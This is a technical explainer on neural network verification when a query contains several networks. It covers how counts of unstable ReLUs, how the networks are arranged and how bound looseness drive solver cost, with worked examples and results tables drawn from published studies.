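# Solver cost and bound looseness when a neural network verification query contains several networks

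## What a verifier does with a query that contains several networks

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The program that attempts the proof, called a verifier or solver, finds a proof, finds an input that violates the property, or stops without an answer, usually because it ran out of time.

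Most work on neural network verification concerns a single network and a property that a person can write as inequalities, for instance that no tiny change to the pixels of a given photograph changes its label. Many useful properties, such as "slow down at stop signs", cannot be written this way because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, as the definition.

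In their example a driving network f reads a camera image x and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. A detector g reads the same image and outputs yes or no. The property is then short:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Here f is the checked network, the one to be verified, and g is a specification network, a trained network that stands in for part of the property. A query with both is called a multi-network query. Any proof is relative to g, so if g misses a stop sign, the property does not constrain f on that image. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not miss the same things.

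### From a property to a search

Verifiers work by negation. Instead of confirming the rule image by image, the verifier searches for one image that violates it: an x on which g outputs yes and f does not output decelerate. Networks of this sort usually produce a score for each possible answer, so the search comes down to finding an x in the input region with

g_yes(x) > g_no(x), and f_c(x) ≥ f_decelerate(x) for at least one other command c.

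The input region is normally a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. If some input x in the region violates the property, the query is satisfiable ("sat") and x is a counterexample. If no such x exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follows the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each specification file as the definition of a counterexample.

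To pass this search to a solver, Xie and colleagues give every neuron a variable and write one constraint that ties it to the neurons feeding it. They then join the constraints for f and g in one conjunction. When they adapted an existing solver, Marabou, to accept such queries, they added an input language that allows several networks, a record of which variable belongs to which network, and a way to report counterexamples across networks. The core of the solver needed no substantial change, since it treats the neurons of a second network as additional neurons in the same query.

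### ReLUs, bounds and splits

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a neuron that takes a weighted sum z of values from the previous layer, called the pre-activation value, and returns max(0, z). When z is positive, the ReLU is on and returns z; otherwise it is off and returns zero. The ReLU is linear in either state, so a network whose ReLUs all have known states is linear from end to end, and linear programming, which is routine and fast, can determine exactly whether a linear property of the network holds. Verification is difficult because the states are not all known.

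The verifier can often determine whether some of the ReLUs are on or off by computing pre-activation bounds, a guaranteed lower limit ℓ and upper limit u for each ReLU's input z over the whole input region. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off throughout the region, and if ℓ ≥ 0, it is on throughout. In both cases the ReLU is stable and needs no further work. If ℓ < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. Instability therefore depends on the bounds as well as the network. A wider input region produces more unstable ReLUs, and so does a looser bound calculation, because a ReLU that is actually always on counts as unstable if its computed lower limit is below zero.

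Bound propagation computes these limits layer by layer. The crudest version passes intervals forward through the network and treats every neuron as if it varied independently of the others. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter version, which encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines (a linear relaxation) and carries the resulting expressions back to the input. This takes about as long as one backward pass in training. A single round over the full region gives the root bound, which is the bound on the property before any splitting. If the root bound is tight enough to prove the property, verification is finished. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose.

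Verifiers usually respond with branch and bound. The verifier splits the query into two subproblems, either by fixing one unstable ReLU to on in one and off in the other, or by cutting the input region in half. It bounds each subproblem again, discards those it can prove, and splits the rest. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, placed first at VNN-COMP 2026. It starts with a gradient search for a counterexample, then computes bounds without splitting, and only then runs branch and bound, processing tens of thousands of subregions at once on a GPU.

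A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Bound propagation alone is incomplete. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry in the same competition, runs a gradient search followed by bound propagation, and it returns "unknown" whenever the bounds are too loose for a proof. A complete verifier can still return "unknown" in practice if it reaches its time limit, because completeness doesn't guarantee a fast answer.

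### Two ReLUs by hand

A toy version of the stop-sign query, with one ReLU in each network, illustrates all of this. The input is a single number x between −2 and 2. The driving network's braking score is f(x) = ReLU(x), and the detector's stop-sign score is g(x) = ReLU(x − 1). The property is that f(x) ≥ 0.8 whenever g(x) ≥ 0.5. A counterexample is an x with g(x) ≥ 0.5 and f(x) < 0.8.

| Subproblem | x | z in f | z in g | f(x) | g(x) | Result |
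|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −3 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | undecided |
| g's ReLU off | −2 to 1 | −2 to 1 | −3 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | proved, g stays below 0.5 |
| g's ReLU on | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | proved, f stays above 0.8 |

At the root, both ReLUs are unstable. The bounds allow g to reach 1 and f to fall to 0, and they don't rule out both happening at once, so the verifier cannot conclude anything. Linear relaxations are also inconclusive at the root, but one split on g's ReLU is enough. When that ReLU is off, the detector's score is zero and the rule imposes no requirement. When it is on, x is at least 1, which makes f's ReLU stable as well. Both subproblems close, so the query is unsat and the property holds.

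The proof needed only one of the two outputs in each subproblem. Li and colleagues treat the implication "if A then B" as the equivalent "not A, or B", so a subregion is finished as soon as the bounds establish either "not A" or "B". In a side-by-side query, some regions are therefore finished because the detector does not fire, and others because the driving network's output meets the requirement.

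Raising the required braking score shows where completeness comes from. If f(x) must be at least 1.2, the bound f(x) ≥ 1 in the last row no longer suffices, but both ReLUs now have known states, so the remaining problem is linear. The condition g(x) ≥ 0.5 means x ≥ 1.5, so f(x) ≥ 1.5 and the property still holds. If f(x) must instead be at least 1.8, the same linear problem has a solution, and x = 1.6 is a real counterexample with a detector score of 0.6 and a braking score of 1.6.

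The method looks better in the toy example because there is a single input, so fixing g's ReLU cuts the range of x in two. With thousands of pixels, the same split imposes a linear constraint on all of them together, which may tighten the other network's bounds only a little.

### Why the search can explode

Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, and the split above avoided checking all of them. In general, n ReLUs allow 2^n patterns, and a naive solver checks a linear problem for each. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, worked with a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLUs each, which allow 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns per network. Their solver, Reluplex, still got through many queries because it ignored the ReLU constraints at first, solved the linear part, and used the bounds it derived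 along the way to fix many ReLUs without splitting on them. Marabou follows the same plan, as Isac (2026) describes in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. It solves the linear part, checks the solution against the ReLUs, and splits if the check fails. The query is unsat only if every leaf of the resulting tree is unsat.

No known method avoids the exponential worst case. The search for a violating input is NP-complete, which means that the existence of one can be checked quickly given the right hint, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the original proofs of this. In their version, the hint is the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which reduces the search to one linear program. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however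 many other neurons the network has. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer and one output.

Adding a second network does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same top label is coNP-complete, where coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions about whether no counterexample exists. The argument is much the same as for one network, guessing the states of the ReLUs in both networks and solving one linear program. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves a similar result for monotonicity, the requirement that an output never falls when a given input rises. Checking monotonicity on an arbitrary trained network is exactly as hard, in complexity terms, as certifying robustness.

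The complexity class stays the same when a query contains several networks, but the number of activation patterns grows exponentially with n, the total number of ReLUs. Two copies of a 300-ReLU network have about 4 × 10^180 patterns, the square of the number for one copy.

### Four ways to connect the networks

How much a second network slows the solver and loosens the bounds depends heavily on where it sits in the query. Until recently VNN-LIB, the standard file format for queries, hid this. Version 1.0 allowed one network with one input and one output, so users merged their models into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file doesn't match the models people deploy, and that merging stops the solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. Their new version lets a query declare several networks.

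Two networks are side by side when they read the same input and only the property relates their outputs. The stop-sign detector is a simple example. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, to restrict a property to realistic images by applying it only where the reconstruction error is small.

A specification network can also come before the checked network in series, so that its output is the checked network's input. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a generator to turn the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers (the latent input) that account for variation in the scene, into a 128-pixel image, and joined it to the controller. The interface, the layer of values that passes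 from one network to the next, has 128 values, but the verifier searches over only the generator's four inputs. However, the guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce.

A downstream specification network evaluates the checked network's output. Li and colleagues give an example from control theory, where a network V assigns each state of a system a score that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every action of the controller lowers the score, the system settles at the target. V therefore takes as input the state that the controller's action leads to. An evaluator trained to recognise unacceptable outputs would also go downstream. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark likewise places a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, after an image generator.

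A query contains copies of the same network when its property compares several runs. To check monotonicity in a credit model, the verifier needs two copies of the network, one for each of two applicants who differ in one risk factor. A counterexample is a pair of applicants. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes this construction, called self-composition, as simply duplicating the network's graph. Equivalence checks compare a network with its compressed or retrained version. A query that follows a controller over ten time steps contains ten copies of it, connected in series. VNN-LIB 2.0 has keywords for declaring that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights, so that the solver can reuse deductions about one for the other.

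A query can combine these arrangements. In the control example, the query evaluates V at both the starting state and the next state, so it contains a downstream network and a repeated copy.

### Where the extra cost comes from

One reason these queries take longer to solve is that they can require more branching. The verifier may have to split on any unstable ReLU in either the specification network or the network being checked. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify robustness around a fixed input for networks with several hundred nodes, but they could handle only a few dozen nodes when comparing two copies of a network over a whole input domain. They attributed the drop to the doubled number of ReLUs and to the larger input region, which left fewer ReLUs stable. Solvers have improved greatly since then, but both causes remain.

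The other part is looser bounds, and the effect is largest when the networks are connected in series. Suppose a downstream network reads u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), using the two ReLUs from the hand example, with x still between −2 and 2. The true value of u always lies between 0 and 1, but interval bounds treat the two terms as unrelated and give −1 to 2. The gap between a computed bound and the true extreme is called relaxation error. If the downstream network passes u into a ReLU, that ReLU is on for every possible input, but the verifier must treat it as unstable because the computed lower bound is negative, and it may split on it.

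## Counting the unstable ReLUs that each network adds

Before starting a search, a user can count the unstable ReLUs that each network adds. This count is a better guide to difficulty than network size. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives the intuition that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than a network with 200 ReLUs that all need it.

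### How to count

1. Fix the input region. It must be the region of the real query, because a count taken on a smaller box will be too low.
2. Compute bounds on the pre-activation value of every ReLU in the joint query, and write down which bounding method produced them.
3. For each network separately, count the ReLUs with ℓ < 0 < u. Call the totals u_f for the checked network and u_g for the specification network.
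4. Repeat the count with each network alone.

The bounding method matters in step 2 because bounds that take little compute make more ReLUs look unstable. Xiao and colleagues found that, on small classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, plain interval bounds overcounted the unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%. A tighter interval method overcounted them by less than 36.8%, and by less than 0.4% in the first two layers. Counts are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

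Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compute interval bounds first, then solve linear programs for tighter bounds only on the ReLUs whose state is still undecided. On one MNIST classifier, this cut the mean time spent on bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image, and the later search explored the same number of nodes.

How to interpret the counts from step 4 depends on how the networks are arranged. When the networks are side by side, the bounds inside f do not depend on g, so each network should have the same count alone as in the joint query. If the counts differ, either the solver is using the property to tighten its bounds or the user merged the files incorrectly. When the networks are in series, only the upstream network keeps its count. Counting the downstream network alone requires choosing an input region, and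 the natural choice for an image network is the full range of valid pixel values. If the network has more unstable ReLUs in the joint query than on that range, the bounds at the interface must extend beyond valid pixel values, and the extra instability comes from relaxation error.

Some ReLUs belong to neither network. An autoencoder used as a specification network needs a reconstruction error, which is usually the sum of the absolute errors of all pixels. Since |t| = 2 ReLU(t) − t, each pixel adds one ReLU, which is unstable unless the bounds show that the reconstruction is always brighter or always darker than the input at that pixel. For a 28-by-28 image, this can add 784 unstable ReLUs, possibly more than either network has. If a detector is built on the same early layers as the checked network, the two share those layers' ReLUs, which should be counted only once.

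Unstable ReLUs are harder to count per network when the networks are merged into a single file. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 contains neural safety certificates, which are networks meant to show that a controlled system stays safe. Ladner and colleagues explain that each file already includes the system dynamics, constraints and control policy, so that a solver can treat it as one network. Anyone who wants separate counts has to work out which layers came from which component. Queries in VNN-LIB 2.0 can avoid this problem, and every benchmark in the competition's regular track now has a version in that format.

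### Counts add and patterns multiply

The joint query has u_f + u_g unstable ReLUs, plus any that the property itself adds. Leaving those aside, the number of patterns is at most

2^(u_f + u_g) = 2^(u_f) × 2^(u_g).

Suppose the driving network has 60 unstable ReLUs and the stop-sign detector has 40. The driving network alone allows up to about 10^18 activation patterns. Adding the detector multiplies this worst case by about a trillion, to about 10^30. With k copies of one network over the same region, the worst-case number of patterns is the number for one copy raised to the power k.

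These figures are upper limits, and many of the patterns never occur. In the two-ReLU example from the previous section, f's ReLU switches on at x = 0 and g's at x = 1. Both are unstable for x between −2 and 2, which would allow four patterns, but only three occur because g's ReLU cannot be on while f's is off.

The depth of the query, measured in layers of ReLUs, is the sum of the networks' depths when they are in series, but only the largest of those depths when they are side by side. If f has four layers and g has seven, the query has eleven layers in series and seven side by side. A monotonicity check with two copies of a network is therefore as deep as the network itself, while a two-layer controller followed over ten time steps gives at least twenty layers. Depth matters because loose bounds on earlier layers loosen the bounds on later ones.

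When a merged file places networks of unequal depth side by side, the shallower network often has to pass its values through extra layers to reach the output. The file may do this with ReLUs that copy their input. Each one receives the output of an earlier ReLU, which is never negative, so it is always on. These copies raise the total number of ReLUs but not the number of unstable ones.

### The size of the region

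The same pair of networks can have a few dozen unstable ReLUs on one region and thousands on another. For a ReLU in the first layer, the reason fits in one formula. Its input is z = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. If every pixel can move by up to r from a centre image c, then z ranges exactly over

w·c + b ± r·S,

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is unstable when r·S is larger than the distance of w·c + b from zero.

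A first-layer neuron that reads 784 pixels, with half of its weights at +0.05, half at −0.05, and b = 0, has S = 39.2. If z is 5 on a particular photograph and each pixel may change by 0.1, z stays between 1.08 and 8.92, so the ReLU is stable. It remains stable up to a change of about 0.13 per pixel. When every pixel can take any value between 0 and 1, z runs from −19.6 to 19.6 and the ReLU is unstable. To be stable over this whole input space, the neuron would need a b of at least 19.6 in absolute value, and it would then either output zero for every image or act as a linear unit. Any first-layer ReLU that contributes something nonlinear is therefore unstable over the whole space.

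Deeper layers are affected more, because wider ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the layers after it. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on solve time by checking in two ways whether an MNIST classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 0.1. In one run they computed the bounds for that small region, and in the other they computed them for the entire input space and imposed the small region only afterwards. The mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the mean number of search nodes from 1.91 to about 650. They did not report the number of unstable ReLUs in the second run, so the experiment shows the total effect of computing bounds over too large a region, not the separate effect of the extra unstable ReLUs, which are probably the main cause.

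Specification networks tend to lead users to verify large input regions. A stop-sign detector, for example, is trained so that users can state a rule about every image with a stop sign in it, and no small ball around one photograph covers all of those images. Only images on which the detector fires matter, but the first round of bounds cannot use this restriction and covers the full box. Safety certificates raise the same problem. Ladner and colleagues point out that the cersyve queries cover the entire state space, whereas most competition benchmarks cover a small neighbourhood of a data point or a part of the space. The cersyve control tasks have only two to six state variables, which gives the solver other ways to reduce the problem.

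The count is also highest at the root of the search. As branch and bound fixes ReLUs or shrinks the region, other ReLUs become stable, just as f's ReLU did in the toy example once g's was on. VeriStable, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), checks subproblems for newly stable ReLUs, on the grounds that many neurons that are nonlinear over the whole input space are linear there.

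### Equal counts, unequal work

Two queries with the same number of unstable ReLUs can still differ enormously. The tent map, a function with one input and two ReLUs, shows how far apart they can be:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The first ReLU has an input between 0 and 1, so it is stable. The second has an input between −1/2 and 1/2, so it is unstable. One copy of T therefore has one unstable ReLU and two linear pieces.

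When k copies of T are connected in series, each takes the previous copy's output as its input. The output of T covers exactly the range from 0 to 1, so with exact bounds every copy has the same input range and one unstable ReLU, for a total of k. (Interval bounds are too loose here and give 2k − 1.) The number of pieces doubles with each copy. Every piece of the function so far runs all the way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so it crosses 1/2 exactly once, and the next copy's unstable ReLU switches at that crossing and cuts the piece in two. After k copies there are 2^k pieces, each with its own on/off pattern, so every pattern that the worst case allows occurs.

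If the k copies instead run side by side on the same input x, there are again k unstable ReLUs, but they all switch at x = 1/2, so only two activation patterns exist. Giving each copy its own breakpoint between 0 and 1 still allows at most k + 1 patterns, because k points cut an interval into at most k + 1 pieces.

| Copies | Unstable ReLUs | Linear pieces in series | Linear pieces side by side, at most |
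|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

In general, if two networks depend on a single input and have p and q pieces, the pair has at most p + q − 1 pieces side by side and can have p × q in series. The number of pieces limits how much work a solver may have to do, but an easy property may need far less. For instance, a solver with exact bounds can prove without splitting that the output never exceeds 1.

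The limit on activation patterns in side-by-side networks loosens as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, 20 first-layer ReLUs can cut the region into at most 211 parts. With 20 or more inputs, they can cut it into 2^20 parts, one for each possible activation pattern. A detector and a driving network read thousands of pixels, so placing them side by side does not by itself make their query easy.

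Networks connected in series can also be much easier to verify than their sizes suggest, if the upstream network's output varies very little. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built queries in which a first network maps the whole input region to a single point and a second network, of any size, takes that point as input. If the bounds are exact, the second network has no unstable ReLUs. Four of the five verifiers they tried solved all five instances in about four to six seconds on average, and the fifth did not support the network's format.

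Troxell and colleagues treat the number of pieces as a source of difficulty separate from the fraction of unstable ReLUs. To estimate it, they sample inputs from the region, compute the gradient of the output margin at each, and count the distinct gradients. A user can do much the same for a multi-network query, but recording the on/off patterns of the unstable ReLUs may work better than counting gradients. For example, k tent maps in series have only the slopes +2^k and −2^k, so counting gradients would find two pieces however many there were. The number of patterns found in a sample is a lower bound on the true number. If nearly every sampled input shows a new pattern, this test can't determine the true number.

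They also estimated how many input directions the margin is sensitive to, and compared this with timeouts on 225 generated queries and 120 older ones. When the margin depended on few directions, the fraction of unstable ReLUs had little effect on the timeout rate. These were robustness queries on single networks, but the result fits the side-by-side tent maps, where many unstable ReLUs do no harm because there is only one input.

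The results also depend on the solver. One family of queries in the same study contains pairs of unstable ReLUs linked so that at least one in each pair is on for every input. Verifiers that bound each neuron separately do not account for this link at first. Within ten minutes per query, PyRAT solved all 14 queries in the family, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. A count of unstable ReLUs is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a query on the same solver.

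### What solve times show

The verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues makes the link between the count and the cost explicit. It translates the query into a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. An unstable ReLU with input z, output y and bounds ℓ and u becomes four inequalities and one such variable a:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a).

The constraints for an unstable ReLU force y = z if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. A stable ReLU does not need the variable a, because its constraint is either y = z or y = 0. The solver branches on the variables a, so only unstable ReLUs add to the search.

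In 2017 Tjeng and colleagues tested five MNIST classifiers to see whether the label stays the same when each pixel can change by up to 0.1. The figures are averages over test images. Here, "certified" training minimised a provable limit on the worst-case error, and "adversarial" training used attacked images.

| Classifier | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out by bounds | Mean time (s) |
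|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 |
| One layer of 500, certified | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs as the other and took almost 40 times as long. The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as either of them, yet it took only a third as long as the adversarially trained one.

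The unstable count alone does not explain the last row. That network has about as many unstable ReLUs as the large convolutional one but took nearly seven times as long. Tjeng and colleagues found a second factor, the number of labels the solver can discard because their scores can never be the highest. For this network, the bounds ruled out none. The equivalent in a multi-network query is a property that can fail in many ways. For example, if a driving network must output "decelerate", the solver must exclude each of its several other commands.

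The times also include computing the bounds, which takes up most of the total when the search is easy. For the small certified network, computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. Its 121 unstable ReLUs allow more than 10^36 patterns, but the search needed fewer than two nodes on average. The worst-case pattern count becomes relevant only when the root bound is too loose to settle the query and the solver has to start fixing ReLUs.

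### Adding instability without changing the function

The five classifiers differ in their training as well as in their unstable counts, so the comparison can't show that instability caused the slowdown. Xiao and colleagues came closer to showing this by training networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs, which made verification 4 to 13 times faster, but the training also changes the function each network computes. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) introduces ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing its outputs.

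In their worked example, a neuron's input z always lies between 3 and 7, so its ReLU is always on. ReluSplitter picks a value inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two:

a = ReLU(z − 4.5) and b = ReLU(4.5 − z).

A third neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b + 4.5). Since a − b always equals z − 4.5, the third neuron returns z, as the original did. But the input to a now runs from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input to b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. The example network goes from two unstable ReLUs to four, and the worst-case number of activation patterns rises from 4 to 16. The function has no more linear pieces than before, and a and b are never on together, so many of the extra patterns cannot occur, but the solver has to rule them out.

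Li and Nguyen took queries that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, applied the rewriting to the first ReLU layer, and tripled the original time limit. For each query, they built a control version that has the same added neurons but keeps them stable. The table gives each time as a multiple of the time on the original query.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median |
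|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Oval21, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
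| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

Extra stable neurons add little solving time in eleven of the twelve rows, while extra unstable ones add a lot on average. The exception is α,β-CROWN on the SRI ResNet queries, which timed out on some control versions but solved both the original and the destabilised versions quickly. Li and Nguyen do not explain these timeouts, which mean that even adding stable neurons can occasionally make a solver time out.

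The medians are much lower than the means, because a minority of queries account for most of the slowdown. Li and Nguyen attribute this to the many trivial queries in their sample, on which the running time is mostly fixed overhead such as loading libraries. Harder queries tended to slow down more, although they often hit the time limit, so the full slowdown is unknown. The largest measured slowdowns, up to a factor of 186, typically came from easy queries, which can slow down more before they reach the limit. When Li and Nguyen used a 20-minute limit to rerun 55 queries that had timed out after rewriting, only 7 finished.

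The median and the mean are both useful to somebody adding a specification network, because the effect depends on how hard the original query is. If the solver settles that query at the root with a comfortable margin, a few dozen more unstable ReLUs may make no measurable difference. If the query already needs a long search, they can make it impractical to solve. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, and their extra unstable ReLUs did not affect α,β-CROWN, possibly because a solver can split a five-dimensional input region directly, without branching on ReLUs.

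VNN-COMP has used ReluSplitter queries since its 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition kept them and included both the original and rewritten versions of the same queries. Troxell and colleagues object that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty. This is a drawback in a benchmark, but it is useful in an experiment.

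ReluSplitter multiplies the weights of the two new neurons by random factors, which Li and Nguyen note can make some bounding methods less accurate. Part of the measured slowdown may therefore come from looser bounds in later layers rather than from the new neurons themselves.

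## How bound error grows from one network to the next

A verifier bounds networks in series from first to last, so any looseness in the first network's bounds carries over to the second and may grow again in the network after that. How much it grows depends largely on how the verifier relaxes each ReLU and what information it passes between networks.

### Intervals and triangles

Interval bounds give each value one lower and one upper limit. For a weighted sum z = w·x + b, the upper limit of z uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The lower limit of z uses the opposite limits. A ReLU then maps the interval [ℓ, u] to [max(0, ℓ), max(0, u)].

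The error from treating values as independent grows with depth even without ReLUs. If two linear layers have n neurons each and random weights of +1 or −1, each weight of the combined layer is a sum of n terms with random signs, typically about 0.8√n in size. Interval bounds add up the n terms as if they all had the same sign. With n = 100, an input of width 1 therefore adds 100 to the computed output width but only about 8 to the true one, so the extra layer makes the bounds roughly 12 times too wide. Each further layer multiplies the error by about √n. Trained weights are not random, and training can reduce the effect. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point to networks trained with interval bounds that reached state-of-the-art verified accuracy.

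A linear relaxation keeps some of the relations between values. For an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z) with ℓ < 0 < u, it uses three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

Together they enclose the ReLU in a triangle with corners at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval and is farthest from it at z = 0, where the gap is

−ℓu/(u − ℓ).

For ℓ = −1 and u = 1 the gap is 0.5, and for ℓ = −0.1 and u = 10 it is 0.099. The gap is always smaller than both |ℓ| and u, so a barely unstable ReLU adds little error. Doubling both limits doubles the gap.

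Bound propagation needs a single line below the ReLU, so it replaces the two lower inequalities with y ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to ReLUs that multiply negative inputs by a small slope a instead of returning zero. The gap left by their upper line is (1 − a) times the standard ReLU's, so the relaxation is slightly tighter over the same interval.

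To find an upper bound on a later quantity, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. It replaces each output with a positive weight by its upper line and each output with a negative weight by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only a linear expression in the input x remains, which is easy to maximise over a box. This procedure, called back-substitution, lets terms in x cancel, which interval arithmetic cannot do.

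### An error recurrence

Let e_k be the error at the k-th interface, meaning the largest distance from a point in the computed region to the nearest set of values that the networks so far can really produce. The distance between two points here is their largest difference in any one coordinate. Let K_{k+1} be the Lipschitz constant of the next network, a limit on how much it can magnify a difference between two inputs. Finally, let r_{k+1} be the error that the next network's own bound calculation adds for the region it receives. Then

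e_{k+1} ≤ K_{k+1} · e_k + r_{k+1}.

Any point in the new region is within r_{k+1} of an output that the network produces from some point p in the old region. The point p is within e_k of a genuine value s. The network's outputs for p and s differ by at most K_{k+1} · e_k, and the output for s is genuine, so adding the two distances gives the formula.

With no error at the start, three networks give

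e_3 ≤ r_3 + K_3 · r_2 + K_3 · K_2 · r_1.

Every later network can therefore magnify the error of the first. If all n networks have the same K and r, the limit is r(Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1), or n·r when K = 1. With r = 0.1 and ten networks, the limit is 102.3 for K = 2, 1 for K = 1, and less than 0.2 for K = 0.5.

In practice, a larger e_k usually produces a larger r_{k+1}, because the triangle gap and the number of unstable ReLUs both grow with the interval. Salman and colleagues warn that this build-up of error can cause trouble in very deep or recurrent networks, and a controller followed over many time steps is in effect a recurrent network.

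Training can lower K, as Le and colleagues showed with a decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from a radio signal. They retrained it with a penalty on an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. On their largest model, this upper bound fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified bound on the average pixel error, which had been above 1 at every noise level, fell to 0.08. This method requires permission to change the network, and too strong a penalty ruins the images.

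### What a box at the interface discards

Suppose an upstream network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The downstream network's first neuron is c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5). At least one of a and b is always zero, so a + b equals |x|, which never exceeds 1, and c is therefore always zero.

A verifier that treats the networks one at a time usually bounds each value at the interface with a separate interval, which together form a box. Here a and b each get the interval from 0 to 1. Their sum can then reach 2, so the input to c ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 and the verifier treats c as unstable.

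If the verifier carries linear bounds back to x instead, it uses the upper lines

a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The x cancels in the sum, leaving a + b ≤ 1. The input to c is at most −0.5, so c is stable and adds nothing to the search.

The limits on a and b were already exact, so more compute would not have reduced the error. The error comes from the shape of the box, which contains the point a = 1, b = 1. That point is a distance of 1 from any pair that the upstream network can produce, so e_1 = 1.

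Such pairs occur in real queries. Le and colleagues write the absolute error of a pixel as ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), where r is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. If r lies between −1 and 1, bounding the two terms separately gives an upper bound of 2 on that pixel's error, instead of 1.

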